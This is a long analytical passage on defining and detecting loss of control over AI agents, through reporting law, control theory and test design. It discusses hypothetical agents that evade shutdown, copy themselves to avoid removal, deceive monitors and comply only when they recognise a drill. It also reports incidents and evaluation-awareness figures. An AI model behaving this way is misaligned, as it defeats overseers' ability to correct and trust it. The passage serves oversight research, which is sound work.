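SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and it covers only losses that injure someone. If a model's shutdown failed in front of ten engineers and a second method worked an hour later, with nobody injured, the developer would have no loss of control to report, even though the failure was observed. The law doesn't require observation either, since the third item in its definition doesn't mention anyone's knowledge. A developer could accept the capacity-based definition and still apply this law by counting an incident when losing the ability to correct the model has led to an injury.

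Requiring an injury does make the incidents easier to see. People generally notice when someone has been hurt, although they may take a long time to connect the injury with a model.

The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. This can count even when nobody is hurt, so the legislature was plainly willing to include some hidden problems. But the deception must be conduct that "demonstrates" increased risk, and the statute leaves open whether that requires an observer. One could argue that it does, because undetected deception demonstrates nothing to anyone. The more natural reading is that the conduct must be good evidence of increased risk, whether or not anyone has looked at the evidence yet.

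The last row of the table matters most for the argument about proof. The July draft's list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to evade the control of a developer or user. A developer that had set a threshold for this capability would have had to report the first model to reach it, even if the model had never evaded anything. Legislators can write a trigger based on what a system could do, because a developer can measure whether and when a model reaches the threshold and argue about the result with a regulator.

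They then took it out. In a second analysis, from September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the bill had been narrowed to address its opponents' concerns. One of the changes it lists limits certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

### The shutdown clause

The July amendments to SB 53 would also have required a developer to state in its published safety protocol whether it had "the ability to promptly shut down copies" of the models it owned and controlled, but they would not have required it to have that ability. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

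The enacted law does not include that clause. Its corresponding item requires large developers only to describe how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The committee's September analysis doesn't list the clause among the cuts, though its removal may come under the "simplifying disclosure requirements" that the analysis mentions.

Losing the clause matters less than it seems to, at least for unnoticed cases. The clause called for developers to state what they could do, but they can state only what they believe they can do. In April the invoice company's managers would have sincerely answered "yes". SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Requiring developers to disclose the date and result of their last shutdown drill would have revealed more, or at least shown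 which companies had held one.

### When the duty to report begins

These laws tie their reporting deadlines to observation. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

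New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a stricter deadline. The state amended it in March 2026, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. Its reporting section, on the New York State Senate's site, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that it has occurred or when they learn "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has.

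The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "serious incident" without mentioning loss of control. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. So a loss of control that injured nobody but seriously damaged property could qualify, whereas California's third item excludes such a case. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident once they have found a link between it and their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

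| Law | What starts the clock | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that make the belief reasonable | 72 hours | 24 hours, on the same condition |
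| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | The provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure |

In all three, awareness starts the duty to report but is not part of what the developer has to report, since an incident must already have happened before anyone can discover it. New York's second trigger shows that an incident and a duty to report can each exist without the other. A developer that reasonably but mistakenly believes an incident has happened must still report it, and nobody has to report a real incident that no one has learned of.

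SB 53's reporting form also separates the date of an incident from the date of its discovery. Developers have to give the date of the incident, which may be long before they found it. The statute doesn't list the date of discovery as a required detail, but one can estimate it from the date of the report. Suppose a developer reports on 20 November that an incident took place on 1 March. If it met the 15-day deadline, it discovered the incident between 5 and 20 November, 249 to 264 days after it happened. This calculation needs a clear incident date. If the problem developed gradually, as when a model becomes better at getting around its monitors, the developer would have to choose a date and defend it.

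An earlier version of the RAISE Act came closer to the observation-based definition. It defined a "safety incident" as a *known* critical harm, or an incident that demonstrated an increased risk of one, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. A harm that nobody knew about therefore didn't qualify under the first part of this definition. The National Law Review also mentions "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" as a reportable event in the earlier version, which fits the capacity-based definition. The amended Act uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and its item on deception has the same conditions as California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

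The laws most likely to embody the observation-based view don't quite do so, because they define incidents as events that happen, whether or not anyone notices them, and then require developers to report the ones they find. The resulting registers therefore contain only observed incidents. Someone who reads an empty register as proof that no developer lost control last year is assuming that control is lost only when a failure is observed.

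The deadlines do show that the definition needs to be more specific than "observed". If a customer watches an agent break out of its limits on Tuesday and tells the developer on Friday, the failure was observed on one of those days, but it isn't obvious which. Automated logs raise the same question, because they might fully record a failure without anyone reading them. The EU rule addresses the first problem by having the deadline run, in some cases, from when a system's user becomes aware of the failure. New York's wording helps with disputes about how sure a developer has to be. It probably doesn't cover unread logs, since it is hard to say that a company has learned facts that none of its staff has seen.

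### The incentive not to look

The main objection to the observation-based definition is that it rewards operators for not looking for faults and gives the best record to the systems that are best at hiding them. Two developers could have the same model with the same hidden fault. The first pays a team to study the model's behaviour, finds that it has been deceiving its monitors, and files a report. The second has no such team and files nothing. The second developer then has the better record in the register, and it has broken no reporting rule.

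This problem is acute for SB 53's item on deception. The legislature included deception because it is dangerous even when it isn't visible. But developers can report only the deceptions they detect, so a completely successful deception will go unreported.

The strength of the incentive depends on the consequences of reporting, and in California the legal consequences are modest. SB 53 penalizes breaches such as failing to report an incident, but not the incident itself. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers it applies to, since they all take in more than $500 million a year. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will be anonymous. Because tests are excluded, a developer that sets a trap for its own model and catches it deceiving its monitors has nothing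 to report under that item, so the law doesn't discourage this kind of search.

The commercial costs are likely to be much larger. A developer that finds a serious fault may have to delay a release or withdraw a product, whether or not a regulator hears of it. This gives developers an incentive not to look for faults, which reporting rules didn't create and a different definition of an incident wouldn't remove. Under the observation-based definition, a developer that avoids looking also appears safe.

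The best reply is to keep the definition and require more observation. Near misses are the simplest addition. They have dates and witnesses, so a regulator can count them without claiming anything about what would have happened. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom set up after his veto, included near misses among the things governments learn about by monitoring other industries. SB 53 as enacted leaves out most near misses, such as the shutdown that failed in front of ten engineers.

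Audits are a second addition, because they bring in observers who don't work for the developer. The Working Group argued for outside assessment because the value of transparency "is naturally limited by the information these developers have", a passage the committee's July analysis quotes. The July draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030. The September version dropped them, and New York's final law doesn't require third-party audits either, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The audits in the July draft would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols, so if a protocol contained no shutdown drill, the auditor would have had none to inspect.

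The third addition is a duty to monitor, where the laws do more. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on their systems' performance after sale, and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents as well as report them. In California, large developers must publish how they identify incidents and then follow those methods, so a developer that promises to monitor and doesn't is in breach even if it finds nothing. However, developers choose the methods themselves. California and New York also require summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. These are due whether or not anything has gone wrong, so a developer can't avoid them by not monitoring, though it may have less to report if it monitors less.

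The three additions make the observation-based definition much harder to exploit and bring it closer to the rival definition. If a regulator makes the invoice company run its shutdown procedure every month and check the servers afterwards, the first drill after March will fail, and that counts as an observed failure. Nuclear reporting rules already treat some test failures as reportable events. With monthly drills, the two definitions would date the company's loss of control at most a month apart, and a regulator might reasonably prefer the one it can enforce.

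That convergence depends on the system behaving in a drill as it would in a real shutdown. The research agent would pass every drill it recognised as a drill, so monthly testing would only add to its record of successes.

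## The view that operators must know enough to have control at all

A monthly drill shows whether a shutdown procedure works, but not whether anybody would use it at the right moment, because in a drill somebody has already decided to use it.

Suppose a wholesaler rents the same kind of agent as the invoice company. Its engineers test the shutdown procedure on the first of every month and check the servers afterwards, and the agent stays off until they restart it. In April a fraudster registers as a packaging supplier, and the agent starts paying him £4,000 a month for boxes that never arrive. The control panel shows only how many invoices the agent has paid and whether any payment bounced, so it looks just as it did in March. The managers would stop the agent within the hour if they knew about the fraud, but by the end of December they still don't know, and the wholesaler has lost £36,000.

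The invoice company's button doesn't work, while the wholesaler's does, but its managers see no reason to press it. Under the capacity-based definition, only the invoice company has lost control. Under the observation-based definition, the wholesaler never loses control, since none of its attempts at correction has failed. Under the knowledge-based definition, both companies have lost control, because neither knows enough to see that its agent needs correcting. People who hold this last view will normally also require a working button, so their definition adds a condition to the capacity-based one.

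Ordinary usage is divided about such cases. A lorry driver whose brakes fail has lost control. If low sun blinds him for two seconds and he hits a parked car, most people would say that he didn't see the car, not that he lost control. But if he drives blindfolded, hardly anyone would say that he is in control, however good his brakes are. The wholesaler's nine months seem more like driving blindfolded than like being briefly blinded by the sun.

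### Control as a loop

Chin and colleagues even count it as a failure of control when a driver has the sun in his eyes, because they require a loop of sensing, decision and intervention for control. They borrow this idea from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The controller gathers information about whatever it wants to influence, uses that information to choose an action, and carries the action out. It then gathers information again, including about what the last intervention did.

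At the wholesaler, the panel does the sensing, the managers decide, and the shutdown procedure is how they intervene. The managers are competent and the procedure is sound, but the control loop is broken because information about the fraud never reaches them.

No sensor captures everything, so what a controller needs to sense depends on the goal. The panel would be enough if the wholesaler only wanted to pay its invoices on time, but it wants to pay only for goods it has received, and nothing on the panel compares payments with deliveries. Chin and colleagues give the example of a bus company that uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut. The data may be accurate, but they include few elderly passengers.

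The decision step needs a model as well as data. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. Chin and colleagues quote it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and take it to mean that a decision-maker needs a good model of what it is trying to influence, including the later effects of its own actions. In the wholesaler's managers' model, the agent pays people who have delivered something. The invoice company's engineers have a model with only one process in it. Both models were accurate at the start of the year but are now out of date.

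The theorem supports the knowledge-based view less than it seems to. Taken literally, it requires a regulator to *be* a model, and in a thermostat that may amount to a switch whose position matches the temperature. A thermostat knows nothing in the ordinary sense. So the theorem supports the claim that a controller's responses must correspond to the state of the thing it controls, which people could manage by following a good checklist they don't understand.

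The same paper draws another distinction that is more useful here. Cyberneticians use "variety" for the range of situations a controller can deal with, and Chin and colleagues separate intrinsic variety, which is what a system *can* do, from effective variety, which is what it *will* do. Both terms describe the controller, which in this case is the managers, the panel and the shutdown procedure together, not the AI agent. The paper's example is a heating system with enough power for a blizzard but set never to run at full power. The room still gets cold, so Chin and colleagues hold that effective variety is what matters for control. The wholesaler can stop its agent on any day between April and December, but nothing will lead it to do so.

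Having control is still different from exercising it, because "will do" here means what would happen if the need arose. A night watchman at the front window would ring his alarm if a burglar came. His colleague in a basement with no cameras has an equally good alarm but wouldn't ring it, because he wouldn't see the burglar.

### Where the loop breaks

Engineers in safety-critical industries have used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for decades to find hazards. An analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands to a process and receive feedback from it. The analyst then looks for commands that could be missing, wrong or late, and for reasons a correct command might have no effect. Barrett and colleagues sort the causes by whether they lie in the controller's decision rules, its model of the process, the process itself, or the sensors, actuators and delays in between.

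Applied to the invoice agents, the method separates cases that "loss of control" runs together.

| Where the loop breaks | Example | Kind of failure | Has capacity gone? | Has knowledge gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The controller gets wrong, late or missing feedback | The panel looks normal while the agent pays a fraudster | Knowledge | No | Yes |
| Something blocks a correct command | An expired password stops the shutdown command from reaching the server | Capacity | Yes | Not necessarily |
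| The system receives the command but doesn't do as it should | The agent stops, and its second process restarts it | Capacity | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The controller has the right feedback and decides badly or late | A clerk spots the fraud on Friday, but only a committee that meets on Thursdays can stop the agent | Decision | No | No |

These are categories of causes, so more than one can apply to the same company. The invoice company's panel, for example, kept the engineers from knowing about the second process and also helped make the Friday evening shutdown fail.

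The last row is awkward for both definitions. The wholesaler's staff know that the agent needs stopping and have the means to stop it, yet the fraudster gets another payment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar hazard inside an AI company, where the safety team orders the shutdown of a coding agent only after it has done damage. The warning may have reached the team late, or the team may have seen the need in time but had to wait for the company's approval process. A supporter of the capacity-based definition could account for the approval delay by measuring response time from the moment somebody sees the need, so that the wait counts against the operators' ability to correct the system. A similar repair wouldn't work for a late warning, because nobody has seen the need yet.

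The same paper defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. One of these abilities, auditing, is a way of finding out about a system rather than acting on it, so a definition written entirely in terms of abilities can still require some knowledge, or at least the means to get it.

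### What an obedient system leaves open

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) use a small mathematical model to work out how much a guarantee that an AI system will always shut down when told to would help someone who didn't know when to tell it. Their example is a chatbot whose developers trained it to keep a person talking for as long as possible.

The model has five stages. First, the system acts, and may influence what the person sees and wants. The person then asks for a shutdown or doesn't. Next, the system decides whether to obey. The system and any other agents it has created then shut down or keep running. Finally, the person gains or loses from the result, as measured by a utility, U.

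A system is *obedient* if a request for shutdown always leads to shutdown. Carey and Everitt distinguish the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so the invoice agent fails this condition even though its original process stops when told to.

Their condition for the human is *vigilance*. A person is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever

E(U | what she can observe) < E(U if the system shuts down | what she can observe),

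where E is the expected value. In words, she asks the system to stop whenever, given the information she has, she would do better on average without it.

Obedience and vigilance together guarantee that the person does at least as well, on average, as she would have done by shutting the system down. Without vigilance, obedience guarantees much less. The chatbot might persuade its user that their conversations are good for her when she would be better off without them. It would still be obedient, because it would close as soon as she asked, but she never asks. The problem can also arise without manipulation. Carey and Everitt discuss a training method called causal indifference, which gives a system no reason to influence the shutdown instruction and some reason to be ready for it. They note that such a system still has no incentive to keep the person properly informed.

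A system is non-obstructive if the person would still do at least as well with it as by shutting it down, even if her wishes and behaviour changed. Carey and Everitt also prove that a system is non-obstructive, for every change that leaves her vigilance intact, if and only if it is obedient and ensures that she is vigilant. If either condition fails, there are possible situations in which she suffers because she failed to control the system. This result is the best formal support for the knowledge-based view, since it treats an operator's inattention as just as serious as a system's disobedience.

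But vigilance describes what a person does, not what she knows. Someone who always asks for a shutdown is perfectly vigilant and needs no information. Information lets her be vigilant while still using the system.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent saves £200 a day in staff time, but on some days it pays a forged invoice, at a cost of £5,000. The panel looks the same every day. If forgeries arrive on one day in a hundred, they cost £50 a day on average, and the wholesaler is £150 a day better off with the agent. The managers then count as vigilant if they leave it running, even on a day when it pays a forger. If forgeries arrive on one day in ten, the agent loses the wholesaler £300 a day on average, and the managers count as vigilant only if they turn it off. They may not know that forgeries are this common, but the expected value depends on how the agent and the forgers behave, whatever the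 managers believe.

Now suppose somebody installs a check that reliably flags forged invoices before the agent pays them. If forgeries arrive on one day in ten, the managers can stop the agent on only those days and gain an average of £180 a day. Without the check, their best option is to leave the agent off and gain nothing.

Constant supervision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also consider "shutdown aligned" systems, which stop without being told whenever stopping would be better for the person. If the wholesaler's agent were shutdown aligned, it would halt when a fraudulent supplier appeared, and the managers' ignorance would not harm them. But it would be odd to say that they controlled it. One chatbot in the model manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks, yet it stops exactly when stopping is better for her. Like Locke's man in the locked room, she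 is content only as long as she wants what she is getting anyway. If she comes to care about being obeyed, she is worse off with this chatbot than with none.

### What meaningful human control demands

Writers on autonomous weapons have argued for years about how much a person must understand to be in control. Many governments and campaigners agree that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, but have often left the phrase undefined. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose an account of it that is also intended for civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

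On their account, control requires more than being present or able to affect the outcome. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on has causal influence over the weapon, but may have too little information to use that influence well. They set two necessary conditions. The first, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The second, *tracing*, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, or is "in the position to understand" them, and also understands that others may hold her responsible for what it does.

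One of their cases closely resembles the wholesaler's. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so it is outside meaningful human control, even though everyone means well. Similarly, the agent's developers may know that it never checks deliveries but assume that customers do, while the wholesaler's managers accept responsibility for payments but assume that the agent checks deliveries.

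The standard is weaker than the knowledge-based definition in two respects. The person who understands the system can be a designer who has no way of stopping it, and she only has to be in a position to understand it. The wholesaler's managers were in that position all along, because the delivery notes and bank statements were in the same building. Requiring only this makes sense for deciding who is responsible, since people are often to blame for what they could easily have found out. But a manager who could have compared the documents and didn't will not know to stop the system.

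Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracking using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would have believed something different had the facts been different. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was responding to snow in the background. It gave the right answers as long as the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't.

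The wholesaler's panel has the same defect. In February every supplier was honest, and the managers correctly believed that the agent was paying the right people. But they would have believed this even if it hadn't been. On Nozick's account they therefore didn't know it, so under a strict knowledge-based definition they were not in control even in February, when nothing was wrong. The wholesaler then didn't lose control in April, when its ignorance began to cost it money, because it had never had control. A critic could reasonably object that a *loss* of control ought to be a change in something.

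### Two directions for an awareness clause

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assesses in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment". It uses this term for a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". People's ignorance therefore helps an event meet METR's definition, whereas it keeps an event from meeting the observation-based one.

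The invoice agent's second process shows the difference, if a single hidden process is enough to count. From March to November, no human knows about it or has permitted it, so it fits METR's description of a rogue deployment, but there is no observed failure. When the engineers find it in November, the observed failure begins and the rogue deployment may end, even if they can't yet remove the process.

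Whether discovery ends a rogue deployment depends on how "or" is read in METR's phrase "without knowledge or permission". In ordinary English, the phrase means with neither, so a deployment would stop being rogue once it was discovered. Agents that everyone could see but nobody could stop would then fall outside the definition, which is surely not what METR intends. If lacking either one is enough, those agents count, but so does a harmless program that somebody approved years ago and everybody has since forgotten. The ambiguity matters little when assessing whether agents could set up such a deployment unseen, but it would matter in a law, because a company might argue that an incident ended when the company noticed it.

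The knowledge-based definition is similar to METR's, but it concerns a different kind of ignorance. The wholesaler's managers know that their agent is running and have given it permission, but they don't know that it needs correcting.

### How much does an operator have to know?

One objection to this view is that if control required complete knowledge of a system, nobody would ever have had it. Nobody can say exactly why a large language model produces a particular sentence, and few managers could explain how their payroll software works. Chin and colleagues accept that absolute control is impossible because sensing is always partial, and note that a shepherd with a dog can control a flock without controlling each sheep.

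The natural reply is that operators need to know only what would change their decision about whether to intervene. In June the wholesaler's managers don't know how the underlying model represents numbers. They also don't know that the agent loses £3 a month by rounding some currency conversions the wrong way, or that the packaging supplier is a fraud. If somebody told them all three facts, they would ignore the first, perhaps mention the second to the developer, and stop the agent because of the third. The reply therefore correctly requires them to know about the fraud, without requiring them to understand neural networks.

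As it stands, though, the reply sets too low a standard for some operators. A manager who doesn't care about fraud would count as knowing enough, because no missing fact would lead him to stop the agent. The test has to be whether a missing fact would change the decision of a competent person with the wholesaler's goals, so the definition depends on a judgement about those goals.

Requiring operators to know every important fact is also too harsh on careful operators. A wholesaler with 2,000 suppliers might check every delivery and still not know that one supplier, after ten honest years, forged a delivery note this morning. Knowing this would change the managers' decision. A business of that size will nearly always have some such unknown fact, so control would nearly always be absent, which was the objection. Using a probability solves this problem, much as it did for the capacity to correct.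 The definition can require that operators would probably find out in time if the system needed correcting, rather than that they know every important fact.

We can then compare the two kinds of failure. The chance that a necessary correction happens is the chance that operators see the need in time, multiplied by the chance that their attempt then works. Suppose the wholesaler has a 10% chance of noticing a fraud in time and a 99% chance of stopping the agent if it does. It will make about one in ten of the corrections it needs. A competitor with good accounts but an unreliable shutdown procedure might have chances of 95% and 60%, and would make more than half. A regulator who inspected only the shutdown procedures would wrongly rank the wholesaler above the competitor.

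The same monitoring can give a company enough knowledge to control one kind of work but not another, because whether a warning comes in time depends on what the system does. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes AI companies that monitor their internal coding agents by reviewing sessions after they have ended, and mentions a delay of 30 minutes. A warning may therefore arrive after the agent's code has gone into use. That is soon enough if the agent is rewriting a help page, but too late if it is deleting backups.

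Operators can also stop knowing enough without anyone making a mistake at the time. The same paper points out that when a company upgrades the model behind an agent, the agent's behaviour may change overnight while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model. Under the knowledge-based definition, the company could lose control at the moment of the upgrade, even if the shutdown command worked as well as before. This loss would have a date, unlike the one in the wholesaler's case.

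The reply is hardest to apply to the research agent, which obeys every order but would copy itself elsewhere if it learned that it was going to be permanently removed. Knowing this would change its engineers' decision, but they could read every log of its behaviour so far without finding it out, because that situation hasn't arisen.

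## Whether a hidden loss of control can be found before it causes a failure

Besides reading logs, the engineers could write a fake planning ticket for the research agent's permanent removal, leave it where the agent will find it, and watch how it responds. An agent that is no longer under their control will reveal this if it believes the ticket is real, but not if it recognises the test.

People who define control by capacity need tests like this to work at least some of the time. If no test could tell operators who can stop their system apart from those who can't, the definition might still be correct, but nobody could apply it, and regulators would do better to count observed failures.

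Many faults, like the invoice agent's, are easy to find with one drill and a look at the servers. Industrial plants test their safety valves on the same principle. The dispute is about AI systems that, unlike valves, might be able to tell a test from an emergency.

### What 300 clean drills prove

Suppose a company drills the shutdown of its agent 300 times and it works every time. If each drill has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − p)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. So if the true rate were 1% or higher, the company would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives nearly the same answer. In the notation used earlier, the company can claim with 95% confidence that R(t) is at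 least about 0.99 for attempts that resemble its drills.

A real demand may not resemble a drill. Suppose that before any drills, the engineers think there is a 5% chance that the agent is evasive, meaning it would evade a real demand. An evasive agent complies whenever it recognises a drill. When it doesn't recognise one, it tries to evade and is detected. An agent that isn't evasive always complies. Let q be the chance that an evasive agent recognises any particular drill. Its chance of passing all 300 drills is then q^300.

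Now imagine 10,000 companies in this position. In 500 of them the agent is evasive, and in 9,500 it isn't. All 9,500 honest agents pass every drill. If q is 99%, about 4.9% of the evasive ones do too, which is 25 agents. There are then 9,525 clean records, and 25 of them belong to evasive agents, or about 0.3%. As a formula:

P(evasive, given 300 passes) = 0.05 × q^300 / (0.05 × q^300 + 0.95)

| Share of drills an evasive agent recognises (q) | Its chance of passing all 300 | Evasive agents with clean records, out of 500 | Chance that an agent with a clean record is evasive |
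|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 1 in 5 million | 0 | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 4.9% | 25 | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 370 | 3.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 500 | 5% |

The drills are very informative in the first row and worthless in the last, although the company's records look identical in all four. Their value depends on how many drills an evasive agent would mistake for real situations. If the agent recognizes 99% of drills, it mistakes three of the 300 on average. If it recognizes 99.9%, the average falls to 0.3, and the company would need about 3,000 drills to get the doubt back down to 0.3%.

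The table is too favourable to the company in two ways. First, it treats each drill as a new chance for the agent to slip up. If the engineers run the same script 300 times, an agent that recognises it once will presumably recognise it every time. If the agent has a 99% chance of recognising the script, 300 passes reduce the 5% only to 4.95%, the same as a single pass. Ten quite different drills could easily provide more evidence than 300 runs of the same one.

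The second is that the engineers don't know q, and drills can't remove their doubt while they can't rule out perfect recognition. Suppose they think q is equally likely to be 99% or 100%. The clean record then lowers the 5% to 2.7%, and no number of further drills could take it below about 2.6%, because a system that recognised every drill would pass those as well.

### How well models recognise a test

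Nobody has published a value of q for shutdown drills. The nearest evidence comes from developers and outside testers who have measured whether models can tell tests from ordinary use (evaluation awareness).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to build tests that models would not recognise as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers simulated a coding assistant at work inside Anthropic. They copied the real assistant's tools and studied how it exchanged requests with Anthropic's servers. A second language model played the users and supplied the results of the assistant's commands. The researchers then gave four models from 2025 a series of research tasks, including some that a model might have reasons to sabotage, such as making its successor less inclined to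 preserve itself.

Simulated transcripts of ordinary coding tasks were hard to tell from real ones. The researchers showed models one simulated transcript and one from the institute's own use of the assistant, and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. Models identified the sabotage scenarios as tests much more reliably, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive.

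Souly and colleagues therefore separate suspicion that comes from the environment, such as a fake-looking file system, from suspicion that comes from the task. Better simulation reduces the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, and it matters most for a shutdown drill. Even if the research agent's engineers used real servers and real colleagues, a ticket for the agent's permanent removal would still be an unusual find.

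This is somewhat reassuring. If the task itself makes a model suspect a drill, the model should be just as suspicious when the task is real. Recognising drills therefore helps an agent evade its operators only if it can also recognise real orders. An evasive agent that mistakes a fifth of real removal orders for drills will comply with that fifth, so its R(t) is 0.2, not zero.

Models do mistake real situations for exercises. In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a stranger's computer during a security exercise that Anthropic believed was cut off from the internet. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that its target might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it said 79% of the time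 that the machine had been built for the exercise, and otherwise that the machine was real but still part of the exercise. The error did harm in this case, but an agent that would otherwise evade removal would have obeyed a real removal order if it had made the same error about it.

Models vary a good deal in how often they remark on being tested. Across the institute's scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples when Apollo Research tested it at high reasoning effort. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate was about 29%, based on the model's internal activity rather than its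 words, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model). These tests differ too much for the numbers to show a trend.

The 41% isn't a value of q, so it shouldn't be put into the formula. If it were, an evasive system that recognised drills at random at that rate would pass ten in a row only about once in 7,000 attempts, and a week of drills would settle the matter. But a model can mention that it may be in a test and then carry on as though it weren't, which the institute's researchers often saw. It can also recognise a test and say nothing. GPT-5 never mentioned testing in their scenarios, but they couldn't read its full reasoning. An average over many scenarios could also conceal one type of test that the model recognises every time.

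A more direct approach is to interfere with the model's ability to recognize tests. The notes on Mythos Preview describe an experiment that weakened the internal patterns associated with awareness of tests and monitoring. The model then cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. We would expect larger changes in those three behaviors if the model had been behaving well only because it knew it was being tested. The result is mildly reassuring, provided that the researchers weakened the right patterns.

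The institute confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models in its scenarios. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. Souly and colleagues accept that they might still miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that it won't be caught. Such a model would be in the bottom rows of the table.

A more recent OpenAI test shows how hard a good result can be to interpret. It is modelled on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The Sol result shows that the test can detect overstepping. Astra may understand its limits better, as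 OpenAI believes, or it may be better at recognising this sort of test. Forkast reports that Astra carried out attacks on software supply chains in simulations run by the UK institute. The two set-ups differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a score of 0% on one test is a poor guide to how a model will behave in another.

### Reading the reasoning

Current models usually work through hard problems in writing before they act. Researchers call this writing a chain of thought, and an operator who can read it has a second way to find an evasive system.

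Suppose the research agent recognises every drill, so its behaviour reveals nothing. In 1% of drills, however, it writes that it will comply because this is only a test, and someone reads the note and understands it. The chance of 300 drills without such a slip is again 0.99^300, and a clean record again reduces the 5% to about 0.3%. If slips happen in 0.1% of drills, a clean record reduces it only to 3.8%. Reading the agent's reasoning can therefore reveal a loss of control even when the agent recognises every drill, but the company has to look for statements that make the agent's obedience depend on being in a test. A remark that it is probably in a test is not enough, because a harmless model may also make one.

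This evidence has become weaker during 2026. OpenAI states in Astra's system card that the model is less monitorable than Sol, meaning roughly that a monitor is less able to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease" for the chain of thought in particular. In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions.

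That conclusion rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they measure its ability to do so more than its tendency to. The company found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because a model probably needs very little reasoning to decide to behave well during an obvious drill.

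According to Forkast, monitoring a model's actions without seeing its reasoning works better for Astra than it did for Sol. This should help operators catch an evasion as it starts, but it helps much less beforehand, because an evasive agent that recognises a drill behaves exactly as an obedient one would. OpenAI now also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which makes it more likely that somebody will notice the first real failure after it happens.

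### What a system could do if it tried

Operators can avoid the question of recognition by asking what a system could do if it tried to evade them. If the research agent couldn't keep a copy of itself running on another machine, its engineers could remove it regardless of how it responded to their tickets.

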